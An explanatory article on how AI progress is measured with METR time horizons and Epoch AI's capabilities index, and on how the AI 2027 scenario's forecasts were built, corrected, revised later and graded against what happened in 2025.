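# Detecting inflection points in AI progress and revising forecasts when progress is slower than expected

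## What an inflection point is and how AI progress is plotted

An inflection point in artificial intelligence (AI) progress is, in common use, the moment when AI systems begin to improve markedly faster or slower than before. Forecasters care about such moments because many of them plot how capable past models were, draw a line through the points and extend it. If the trend has changed, the dates they predict from that line are wrong. A related problem is deciding how far to move the forecast date for a future system when that date is near and nothing like the system exists yet.

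Both problems became practical between spring 2025 and December 2026, when the AI Futures Project, a small research group that publishes its forecasts as probabilities over dates, moved its expected dates later and then earlier again. Much of the argument was about two charts of AI progress and what a bend in either would mean.

### Growth rates, doubling times and log scales

The first chart plots the time horizons of AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the measure in March 2025. Time horizons have grown exponentially, so researchers describe their growth by a doubling time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives a doubling time of seven months, which may have shortened to four months in 2024.

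Doubling every four months produces much faster growth than doubling every seven. A quantity that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year, which is about 3.3 for seven months and exactly 8 for four. Over two years, the factors are about 11 and 64. After METR revised its estimates with a larger set of tasks, the post *METR Time Horizons* put current growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024.

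On an ordinary axis, equal distances represent equal additions, so the gap between one hour and two hours is the same size as the gap between ten and eleven. A logarithmic (log) axis uses equal distances for equal multiples, so one to two takes up as much room as ten to twenty. A quantity that doubles at a steady rate therefore rises the same distance in every doubling period and forms a straight line. If h(t) is the horizon after t months and d is the doubling time in months, then log₂ h(t) = log₂ h(0) + t/d, which is a line with slope 1/d. A shorter doubling time makes the line steeper.

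On a linear axis, steady doubling always seems to shoot up in the last few months of the chart, whatever the end date. On a log axis, steady doubling is a straight line, so a real change in the growth rate appears as a bend. The explainer *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* uses a log axis for this reason, to show a faster trend that seems to begin in 2024.

### Four changes that share one name

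Suppose the best model's time horizon is one hour and has doubled every seven months. At least four things could happen next that someone would call an inflection point.

The growth rate could change on some date and stay changed. This is a slope change, which statisticians also call a structural break. On a log chart, the line bends at that date and continues straight at a new slope.

The horizon could also jump once and then go back to growing at the old rate. This is a level shift, and it appears on the chart as a step between two parallel lines. A fourfold jump is two doublings, so it brings every later milestone forward by fourteen months.

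Under gradual acceleration, each doubling takes a little less time than the last, and the line curves smoothly upward. Forecasters call this superexponential growth. If the first doubling takes seven months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into seventy months. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) argues that time horizons must eventually grow in some such way, because an AI that outperformed people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. Progress could also slow, according to the same post, because chips, investment and energy may not keep growing at their present rates.

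Mathematicians use the term for the last case. An S-curve rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off below a ceiling. Its inflection point is the midpoint, where growth per month is fastest and then begins to slow. In everyday use, the phrase means nearly the opposite. On a log chart, the standard S-curve (the logistic) has no S shape. It starts out almost straight and bends downward throughout, and by the midpoint its percentage growth rate has dropped to half its early value.

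Simple arithmetic shows how the four cases diverge from a common start at one hour.

| What happens from now on | Hours after 12 months | After 24 months | After 36 months | Shape on a log chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change: doubling every 7 months | 3.3 | 11 | 35 | Straight line |
| Slope change: doubling every 4 months | 8 | 64 | 512 | Corner, then a steeper line |
| Level shift: fourfold jump, then every 7 months | 13 | 43 | 141 | Step, then a parallel line |
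| Gradual acceleration: each doubling 10% shorter | 3.4 | 16 | 116 | Upward curve, no corner |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 40 hours | 3.1 | 8.7 | 19 | Downward curve |

The level shift gives the highest numbers for about the first nineteen months. The slope change then overtakes it and has a far larger effect in the long run. Gradual acceleration and the S-curve are even harder to spot because after a year both are still within about 5% of the unchanged trend. No existing measurement is precise enough to detect a difference that small. METR (2026) put the error bars on a single model's time horizon at about a factor of two in each direction.

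METR does not fit S-curves to its data because the early part of an S-curve looks like steady doubling. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, small differences in the early points can therefore produce very different ceilings. Statistical tests for a change in trend also require an assumption about its shape. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, acknowledges that its early simulations assumed a single breakpoint, while a real acceleration might be more continuous.

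### How METR computes a time horizon

METR's method comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). The researchers assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, picking out which of four files is a shell script, took people a few seconds. A task of about an hour was to write a program that converts data from one format to another, and an eight-hour task was to make a tool for testing financial trades much faster. Skilled professionals were timed on most of the tasks, and the researchers used the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. For 21 tasks, they had to estimate the length instead.

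Thirteen AI models released between 2019 and 2025 then tried the tasks, about eight times each. For every model, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve linking its chance of success to the length of the task:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and h and β are estimated separately for each model. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The number β sets how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes through 80%, which METR (2026) gives as h × (1/4)^(1/β).

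Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original study, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. Those figures imply a β of about 1. The fitted curve is symmetric on the log scale, so the model's predicted chance of completing a four-hour task is about 20%.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person about two hours, though the name misleads many readers into thinking the AI works that long. The AI usually finishes much sooner. Its chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks rather than being 50% on each. METR gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

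Kwa and colleagues plotted the log of each model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. The doubling time was 212 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. Horizons at the 80% level were much shorter but doubled at almost the same pace, every 213 days.

The slope of this line is more reliable than any one point on it. If the task collection contains too many easy items, every model's horizon comes out too long, and the line moves up without tilting much. In a reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed doubling times by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in those times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, raises a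 separate doubt about whether equal multiples of human time are equal steps in difficulty for an AI.

### How Epoch AI joins many benchmarks into one index

The other main chart plots the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for a model's general ability. Epoch AI built it to get around a weakness of benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models. A benchmark distinguishes between models only while they score in the middle, because weak models all score near zero and strong ones all score near 100%. Models now improve so fast that scores on most benchmarks rise from near zero to near 100% within a few years or even months.

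The remedy comes from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets it out, the formula is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α the benchmark's slope. For a given slope, the expected score depends only on the difference between capability and difficulty, and a model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. In Epoch AI's example, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. To go from an expected score of 20% to one of 80%, a model has to gain about 35 points of capability for WeirdML but only about 13 for ARC-AGI.

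Epoch AI's curve has the same form as METR's, but Epoch AI infers difficulty from the scores, while METR bases it on how long the work takes humans.

This inference works only because some models have been tested on several benchmarks. Suppose an easy benchmark and a hard one both have a slope of 0.2, and model X scores 88% on the easy one and 12% on the hard one. By the formula, X's capability is ten points above the easy benchmark's difficulty and ten points below the hard one's, so the two difficulties are twenty points apart. Model Y has been tested only on the hard benchmark and scores 50%, which places it ten points above X. The formula can then predict Y's score on the easy benchmark. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks at once, using a computer to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fitted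 1,324 scores. The method doesn't use release dates, so it doesn't force the trend over time to be straight.

The ECI scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary. Adding ten to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. An ECI of 145 therefore has no meaning by itself, and neither does a rise of a given number of points a year. But Epoch AI treats a change in the yearly rise as a sign that progress has sped up or slowed down.

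An ECI chart doesn't need a log axis because the index already behaves somewhat like a logarithm. When Epoch AI launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. As long as that relation holds, progress that doubles the time horizon at a steady rate should appear as a straight line on both METR's log chart and Epoch AI's linear chart, and a bend in one should also appear in the other.

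### From a trend to a date

A careful forecast of when something will happen spreads probability over many dates. In December 2025 Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate coding by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032 and a 90% chance by 2085. The distribution is lopsided, as most such forecasts are, because an event can come decades later than expected but only a few years sooner.

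When a probability distribution is lopsided, it matters which summary figure a forecaster quotes. For example, at the start of 2026 a forecaster might give an event a 10% chance of happening in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, with the remaining 45% spread thinly over later years. The mode, or most likely year, is 2027. The median is 2029, the year in which the cumulative probability passes 50%. The forecaster can therefore say both that 2027 is the most likely year and that the event will probably not have happened by the end of 2027.

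The hazard rate is the chance that the event happens in the next short interval, given that it has not happened yet. In the example, the forecaster gave the event a 15% chance of happening in 2028. If it has not happened by the start of 2028, the 30% probability assigned to earlier years is ruled out and 70% remains, so the hazard for 2028 is 15 divided by 70, or about 21%.

Two recurring events also need definitions. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) define an Automated Coder (AC) in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* as an AI good enough that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) extends the idea to all research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) place it roughly at the point where a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's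 best human researchers working without AI. The AI Futures Project's model also limits the AC to 5% of the company's computing power and the SAR to 1% for its research work.

Neither definition is stated in terms of a time horizon or an ECI score, so a forecaster working from a chart must guess which value corresponds to the milestone. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead doubt that any finite horizon corresponds to an AC. The slope of the trend matters at least as much as the threshold. In December 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project ran the group's model with steady exponential growth in time horizons, and it predicted an AC in 2034. With the more recent doubling time of about four months and everything else held fixed, it predicted 2030.

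Whether the faster pace was a lasting or temporary change in slope therefore made a difference of four years. Has the trend changed, and if so, in which of the four ways? When a system doesn't arrive by the date a forecaster expected, how much later should the new forecast be?

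## Spring 2025: the expectations that later progress was judged against

People who later called AI progress fast or slow were mostly comparing it with METR's March 2025 paper on time horizons and *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about superhuman AI that the AI Futures Project published on 3 April 2025. METR has since re-estimated its trend with more tasks, and the AI Futures Project has replaced the model behind its story, so none of the dates below is a current forecast.

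### One METR dataset, two trends

Kwa and colleagues first looked for a trend in nine models from 2023 and 2024, whose time horizons doubled about every six months. When they kept only the 2024 models, the doubling time fell to about three months, and they concluded that no extrapolation from so short a record would be robust. So they wrote 66 very short tasks, some of which take a person only a second or two, to measure GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which could not do the longer tasks. This extended the record back to 2019 and gave the doubling time of 212 days.

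"Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" left open whether progress had sped up in 2024. Models from that year alone gave a doubling time of 104 days, about half the long-run figure, and the two strongest recent models, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were above the long-run trend line. But the faster trend for 2024 and 2025 was based on only six models. Kwa and colleagues thought the difference between the two trends was hard to distinguish from noise and left a formal test to later work.

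A second benchmark seemed to support the faster trend. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source software projects, time horizons doubled about every 70 days. Kwa and colleagues attributed much of that speed to the benchmark's annotators, who estimated how long each task would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours learning the code. This assumption lowers the estimates for easy tasks by a much larger proportion than those for hard tasks, so weak models get horizons that are too short and later models seem to have improved faster than they did.

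Kwa and colleagues then estimated when AI would reach a time horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. On the 2019–2025 trend, their central estimate was late 2029, with an 80% interval from late 2028 to early 2031. On the 2024–2025 trend, there was a 50% chance that it would happen in 2027 or early 2028. Their summary of the work put the difference at about two and a half years.

The difference is this large because an error in the doubling time is repeated at every remaining doubling. Going from o1's horizon of 39 minutes to 167 hours takes about eight doublings. At 218 days each, the long-run figure that Kwa and colleagues used for this example, they take 4.8 years. At 104 days each, they take 2.3 years. An error in the starting point counts only once. If o1's true horizon were half as long, the extra doubling would move the date by 0.6 years. Even a tenfold error in the horizons would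 shift it by only about two years.

A short window also makes the doubling time easier to misestimate. Suppose horizons double every 212 days, but the first measurement is half the true value and the last is twice the true value. These errors add two false doublings, which shorten the apparent doubling time to 178 days over a six-year window. Over one year, they shorten it to 98 days, which would look like a dramatic acceleration. This is an extreme case, since METR's errors tend to affect all models in the same direction, but it shows why six models were weak evidence.

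The long window has a different weakness, which is that it is a good guide only if whatever drove progress from GPT-2 onwards is still driving it. Kwa and colleagues saw reasons to think that recent trends predict the future better than those from before 2024. One possible reason was that developers had begun to train models to carry out long sequences of actions, rewarding them when the final result was right. If that method kept producing gains, the faster growth would last, but if it had produced only some easy gains, 2024 was a one-time jump and growth would slow again. Kwa and colleagues leaned towards faster growth, though the range they were fairly confident of was wide, at one to four doublings a year.

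### The milestones and the curve in AI 2027

*AI 2027* took the fast side of that range and went beyond it. In this scenario, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) followed a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems increasingly do its AI research. They measured the effect with a research multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means the company makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. They assumed that better algorithms account for about half of AI progress and more computing power for the rest, so a multiplier of 10 speeds up overall progress only about fivefold.

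| Date in the story | Milestone | Research multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Unreliable AI agents; 65% on OSWorld (basic computer tasks) and 85% on SWE-bench Verified | Not given |
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 speeds up research inside OpenBrain; 80% on OSWorld and 85% on Cybench (hacking tasks) | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 is almost as good as top human experts at research engineering | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 is a superhuman coder | 4 |
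| June 2027 | Most of OpenBrain's human staff can no longer contribute usefully | 10 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human | 50 |

A superhuman coder, the milestone on which the later dates depend, can do any coding task that the company's best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply. AI 2027 describes its forecast as much better grounded through the end of 2026 than afterward. The earlier part mostly extends straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. From 2027 the forecast depends on AI speeding up its own development, and AI 2027 says that year's events could plausibly run up to five times faster or slower.

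The date did not come from METR's chart. In a discussion under *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo explained that the team had formed its views and mostly finished writing before METR published it. In a 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland recalled Kokotajlo's own reasoning that models were already good at most things except long projects, and that developers had barely begun to train them for those.

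The chart did shape the numerical forecast that accompanied the story. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months, a compromise between METR's long-run and recent figures. Lifland gave a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before, a 45% chance that the doubling time would stay constant, and a 10% chance that it would lengthen. The case for shortening rested partly on the apparent speed-up in 2024 and partly on an intuition that moving from one-month to two-month projects requires fewer new skills than moving from one-hour to two-hour ones.

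The effect of this assumption depends on the time horizon a superhuman coder needs. Lifland's central guess was ten years of human work, and Jurkovic's was six weeks. Ten working years of 2,000 hours are about 16 doublings away from 15 minutes. At a steady 4.5 months each, those doublings would end in spring 2031. If each took 10% less time than the last, they would end in spring 2028. Jurkovic's six weeks are only ten doublings away, so the same assumption brings the date forward much less, from the end of 2028 to the summer of 2027. These calculations leave out several parts of the full model, including how AI would speed up AI research along the way.

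A second method started from RE-Bench, a set of difficult tasks in machine-learning engineering. The forecasters estimated when AI would match the best humans on it, and then how many months of progress, at the 2024 pace, separated that point from a superhuman coder. They estimated each skill gap separately, such as handling very large codebases or working without ready-made tests. Lifland's median estimates for the gaps add up to about 43 months, while those of professional forecasters at FutureSearch add up to about 75. Much of the disagreement was over working without outside feedback, for which Lifland allowed six months and FutureSearch 18, and over unforeseen difficulties, for which they allowed about six and 15.

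The calculations also contained mistakes. The curve printed with the scenario was supposed to show each doubling taking 15% less time than the last, but a programming error made it rise too steeply in 2025. The AI Futures Project acknowledged this error and a separate one in the forecasting model in its *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025). Corrections and improvements, most of them prompted by two outside critics, moved the median of Lifland's time-horizon model from August 2027 to November 2029. The estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

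The first new data had seemed to favour the scenario. The revised edition of METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) put the time horizon of OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, at about 110 minutes, almost twice that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released two months earlier. Scott Alexander, one of the scenario's authors, welcomed the result as matching the scenario's faster curve. Kokotajlo thought it was much too early to tell. As the team later conceded, the result was minor evidence, and it was better evidence of how fast horizons were doubling than of whether the doubling time was shrinking.

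### A story about the most likely year

Few of the people involved expected a superhuman coder as early as March 2027. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the project began but had moved to 2028 by publication. Lifland's was 2030, and the FutureSearch forecasters, who did not write the scenario, had a median of 2033. In *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander explained that the scenario kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's single most likely year and changing it would have been annoying. He suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that about one future in five would move at least that quickly.

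"Most likely year" and "one in five" sound incompatible, but one distribution can produce both. Suppose that in April 2025 a forecaster describes the wait for a superhuman coder with a lognormal distribution, a standard right-skewed curve that Lifland and Jurkovic also used for many of their inputs. It has a median m and a spread σ, and its peak lies at m × e^(−σ²), always earlier than the median. With a median of four years and a spread of 0.8, the peak comes after 2.1 years, in May 2027, and the median falls in April 2029. The probabilities for single years are:

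- 13% for 2026
- 17% for 2027
- 15% for 2028
- 12% for 2029

2027 is the most likely year, but the chance of arrival is only 21% by the peak in May 2027 and 32% by the end of that year.

Readers had good reason to take 2027 as the central forecast. The year was in the title, and the front page described the scenario as the authors' "best guess" and gave predictive accuracy as the goal. The explanation that 2027 was the mode and that the medians were later was in an expandable box in the chapter for March 2027. The story format added to the confusion because it gives each event one date and leaves out the other dates it might have had. Kokotajlo and colleagues added a clarification to the front page on 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication.

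*Comments on AI 2027* (2025), a LessWrong post, objected that by the AI 2027 authors' own beliefs, events would discredit their warning just before anyone needed it. Lifland replied that every author considered roughly 2027 the single most likely year for a superhuman coder and gave at least a 20% chance of one by then, with Kokotajlo at nearly 50%. He thought this justified the date, but shared the worry about lost credibility and conceded that the team perhaps should have made the story slower.

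*AI 2027* was written by repeatedly asking what would most plausibly happen next, which may also have made its story too fast. Max Harms, in *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compared this to planning a building project one step at a time and leaving no room for surprises. Wars, tariffs and new regulations are each unlikely in any given month, and he argued that such surprises can delay AI by more than lucky breakthroughs can hasten it. Lifland later gave the similar example of a drastic event with a 3% chance each month. In any single month it most likely won't happen, but the chance of at least one such event over the 30 months from April 2025 to September 2027 is 60%.

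Harms predicted that people would look back on the scenario and call it too fast. He also noted that other forecasts had a gap between mode and median. On the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold, the probability curves for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work, peaked around 2027 and had medians in 2031.

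### What each kind of forecast commits its author to

Forecasters can check an extrapolated trend against every new model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of 59 minutes in February 2025, so METR's range of one to four doublings a year implies a horizon of between two and 16 hours a year later. The long-run trend implies about three hours and the 2024 rate about 11. A single measurement can be off by a factor of two either way, so even the error ranges around these two predictions overlap slightly. It would therefore take a run of models outside METR's range to show that the forecast was wrong. The forecast also covers only the kind of task measured, which in METR's case was software tasks that a computer could score.

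A dated scenario makes so many claims that some of them are bound to fail. Lifland recalled giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals that the story's AI develops. The benchmark scores predicted for 2025 and early 2026 are much fairer tests, because they are precise and can be checked early. If there is no superhuman coder in March 2027, the story will have been wrong, but that would be consistent with Lifland's own forecast, which put most of its probability later. Lifland and colleagues therefore came to grade the scenario by its pace as well as its dates, and in 2026 they judged that events were moving at about 70–90% of the predicted speed. The AI Futures Project had already published a new model in December 2025 that put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one.

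Polls of experts or professional forecasters produce probabilities, which express uncertainty but are hard to refute. The three FutureSearch forecasters had a combined 80% interval for the arrival of the superhuman coder that ran from 2027 to beyond 2050. Only an arrival before 2027, or none for decades, would fall outside that interval, and the forecast allows a 20% chance of one or the other. Such forecasters' errors can be detected sooner only if they also answer many questions with near deadlines, such as next year's benchmark scores.

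Company leaders made the least testable predictions. Kokotajlo and colleagues noted in their preface that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, and warned against dismissing this as hype. But these predictions included no intermediate steps that could be checked before about 2030. A weaker claim, such as the January 2025 statement by Anthropic's chief executive that AI could surpass human intelligence by 2027, cannot be proved wrong, because "could" is compatible with any outcome. AGI is also defined loosely enough that a company can decide when it has succeeded. In the scenario, OpenBrain does this in July 2027, when it releases a cheaper version of Agent-3 and announces the same day that it has achieved AGI.

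## Late 2025: progress falls behind the AI 2027 scenario

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and much of the press took it as evidence that AI progress was slowing. New Scientist described its gains as modest, and the Financial Times asked whether AI was hitting a wall. In *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, Cal Newport attributed part of the earlier excitement to company heads' increasingly bombastic claims. Two days after the release, David Sacks, the Trump administration's AI adviser, said that the "Doomer narratives were wrong."

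Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* (2025) argued that these critics were comparing GPT-5 with rival models only a few months old, whereas people in 2023 had compared GPT-4 with much older technology. New Scientist's reporter had pointed to MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. GPT-3 scored 44% on it and GPT-4 scored 86%, while GPT-5 added only a few points. GPT-5 could not have repeated GPT-4's 42-point gain, because the maximum score is 100%. On SWE-bench Verified, where there was still room to improve, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 solved 2.8% of the problems and GPT-5 solved 65%.

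METR's time horizons don't have that ceiling. They rose from nine seconds for GPT-3 to five minutes for GPT-4 and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. Obsolete pointed to a possible slowdown, since the horizon grew about 33-fold between GPT-3 and GPT-4 but only about 27-fold between GPT-4 and GPT-5. But GPT-5 came 29 months after GPT-4, compared with 34 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4, so the doubling time fell slightly, from 6.7 months to 6.1.

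### Why an on-trend year made early dates less likely

That August, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, also pushed back his forecast, but not because he thought progress had stalled. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he estimated that METR's horizons were doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 185 days in 2024 and every 210 days historically, so progress on software tasks was on or above trend.

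Greenblatt had thought much faster progress was plausible, such as an eight-hour horizon by August. His reason was that companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results, and were attempting training runs much bigger than GPT-4's. They did both, but no very large jump followed. He also noted that the data fitted a one-time gain from o3 in April, with progress since then closer to the old rate, which would be a level shift rather than a change in slope.

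The measurements could not settle whether progress was following the long-run trend or the faster one. By August, METR had estimated horizons of 94 minutes for o3 and 138 minutes for GPT-5 on its original tasks. That is just over half a doubling in a little under four months, or about the long-run pace. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the horizons at 121 and 214 minutes, using 228 tasks instead of 170. These figures imply a doubling time of about four and a half months, much nearer the fast trend. The 95% interval for GPT-5 was 117 to 480 minutes, so neither estimate of the pace was secure.

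Greenblatt expected the time horizon to double about every 170 days over the next two years. Starting from GPT-5, the horizon would reach two working weeks around the beginning of 2028. He thought AI research might speed up substantially once AI could complete one-month tasks 80% of the time, which at this pace was four years away. Reaching that point by the start of 2028 would require a doubling every 96 days, which he gave about a 25% chance. Even then, automating research engineering would probably take more than another year, and the rest of AI research another three to 18 months.

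His probability of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 therefore fell from about 25% to about 15%, while his probability for the start of 2033 fell only from 50% to 45%. Full automation by 2029 had depended on a jump that didn't happen. The 2033 estimate fell less because full automation by then needed only steady progress, and a year of steady progress made it less likely that AI was already near the top of an S-curve.

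One reader objected that this was a lot to infer from a single release. Greenblatt replied under the Redwood Research post that most of the update came from the year so far, not from GPT-5. He later reversed the update in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, raising his estimate of the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 back to just under 30%.

### Kokotajlo's revisions and the December 2025 model

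Daniel Kokotajlo also moved his forecast later. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists his medians for AGI, here meaning AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His median was 2028 when *AI 2027* came out, and by August, when he discussed the question with Greenblatt, it was the end of 2029. In November he wrote that things seemed to be going "somewhat slower" than the scenario and forecast AGI around 2030, with lots of uncertainty.

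On 30 December the AI Futures Project published its new model. It extends METR's time-horizon trend until it reaches the horizon the team guesses an Automated Coder (AC) would need. It adjusts the trend for slower growth in computing power and staff, for AI's own contribution to research, and for doublings that become easier. After the AC arrives, progress depends mainly on what the team calls research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. Kokotajlo's median forecast for the AC was late 2029, and Lifland's was mid-2032.

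The AI Futures Project compared the new model with the old one, using Lifland's median estimate for every input. The forecast for the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031, and the team broke down this five-year shift roughly as follows.

| What changed | Added delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it fully automates coding | 2 years |
| Computing power and staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
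| Experiments need computing power as well as labour | 1 year |
| New estimates of other inputs, mostly about time horizons | 1 year |

The two-year item came mostly from mistakes in the old model. It had implicitly assumed that if AI permanently doubled the speed of software research, software efficiency would grow twice as fast forever. But discoveries get harder as a field advances, so the same effort produces less progress. The old model had also overestimated the uplift from intermediate AI systems, and a programming bug caused about half of that overestimate.

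Only 0.6 years of the five-year delay came directly from 80% time horizons growing more slowly than the team had expected. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that its modelling changes had moved its views more than new evidence had. The length of the delay also depends on which version of the old model is used for comparison. The version that assumed steady exponential growth in time horizons gave a date of September 2028, which makes the delay 3.25 years.

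Kokotajlo thought the rapid expansion of reinforcement learning was a more likely explanation for METR's faster trend since 2024 than the start of superexponential growth, which would have supported an earlier date. Progress on other benchmarks had sped up too, and nobody had a theoretical reason to expect superexponential growth on those. Companies could expand reinforcement learning quickly while it was a small share of their training compute, but not once it made up most of the total, so he expected growth to fall back towards the long-run average.

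He was not very confident in any of this. He felt intuitively that the AC could not be more than five years away, but he mostly deferred to the model. He kept the model's median but widened the range around it, giving a 9% chance of dramatic events by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that AGI would still not exist in 2050.

### What the newspapers compared

In January 2026 several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had postponed his prediction. The Guardian's headline was about a leading expert delaying the timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity." The AI Futures Project published its list of past medians to correct these articles, and objected to three things in them.

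Some articles implied that the team had been confident about 2027, which it never was. Several also compared 2027, the mode of the old forecast, with the date the new model gives when every input is set to its median. That date is neither the mode nor the median of the new forecast. The median is the date by which half of the model's runs reach the milestone, across thousands of runs with different inputs. It can be far from the date given by median inputs if some combinations of inputs cause very long delays.

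The articles also attributed the website's default date to Kokotajlo, although it used Lifland's inputs. This was noted on the site, but the team changed the default to Kokotajlo's inputs anyway. The team also conceded that it had not prominently displayed its old medians or its new mode, which made the error an easy one to make.

The size of the apparent delay depends on which forecasts are compared. It is almost five years between the scenario's superhuman coder in March 2027 and the new model's date of December 2031. Kokotajlo's own median for AGI moved by about two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030.

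### Grading the 2025 predictions

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* attempted to measure how far events had fallen behind the scenario, which none of these revisions had done. It covered 15 numerical predictions, seven of them about computing power, with a stated cutoff of exactly the end of 2025.

Each prediction received a pace multiplier, which is the speed of real progress divided by the speed in the scenario. If a measure takes *r* months to reach the level that the scenario predicted after *a* months, its multiplier is *a*/*r*. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025. In the scenario, valuations reached $500 billion in June, but OpenAI reached that level in October. Two or three months of scenario progress took about six months, and the team's multiplier for valuation was 44%.

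| Measure | In the scenario | What happened | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | From 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5%, by Claude Opus 4.1 | Far behind |
| 80% time horizon for coding | Corrected curve to a superhuman coder in March 2027 | Slightly ahead of the curve | 104% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 | 44% |
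| AI's uplift to software research | Rising from April 2025 | Late-2025 estimate close to the scenario's starting value | 17% |
| Computing power | Continued growth | Mostly as predicted, though perhaps no training run much larger than GPT-4.5's | Mostly on pace |

The time-horizon figure depends on which of the scenario's curves is used for comparison. Progress was only 66% as fast as the curve on the graph that the team originally shared, which contained an error.

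The AI Futures Project grouped the predictions into categories and took means and medians across the categories. The results ranged from 58% to 66%, which it summarized as roughly 65%. Across the 15 individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median was 84%. The project thought the figures for individual predictions were less informative because almost half of the predictions were about computing power. It was most unsure how capable an AI a given amount of computing power would produce, and it could track capabilities directly.

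The calculation left out the qualitative predictions, most of which were on pace. AI agents appeared but were unreliable and struggled to find a wide audience, while coding agents quickly became popular. The top American companies were closer together than in the scenario, at most about two months apart instead of three to nine.

### From a multiplier to a new date

To convert a date, take the time between April 2025 and the event in the story, divide it by the multiplier, and count forward from April 2025 again:

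new date = April 2025 + (scenario date − April 2025) / multiplier

The scenario's takeoff, from full automation of coding to superintelligence, fills 2027. That year begins 21 months after April 2025 and ends 33 months after it. Dividing by 0.65 stretches these intervals to about 32 and 51 months, so the takeoff would run from December 2027 to June 2029. This matches the team's own result of late 2027 to mid-2029. The other averages give quite different dates.

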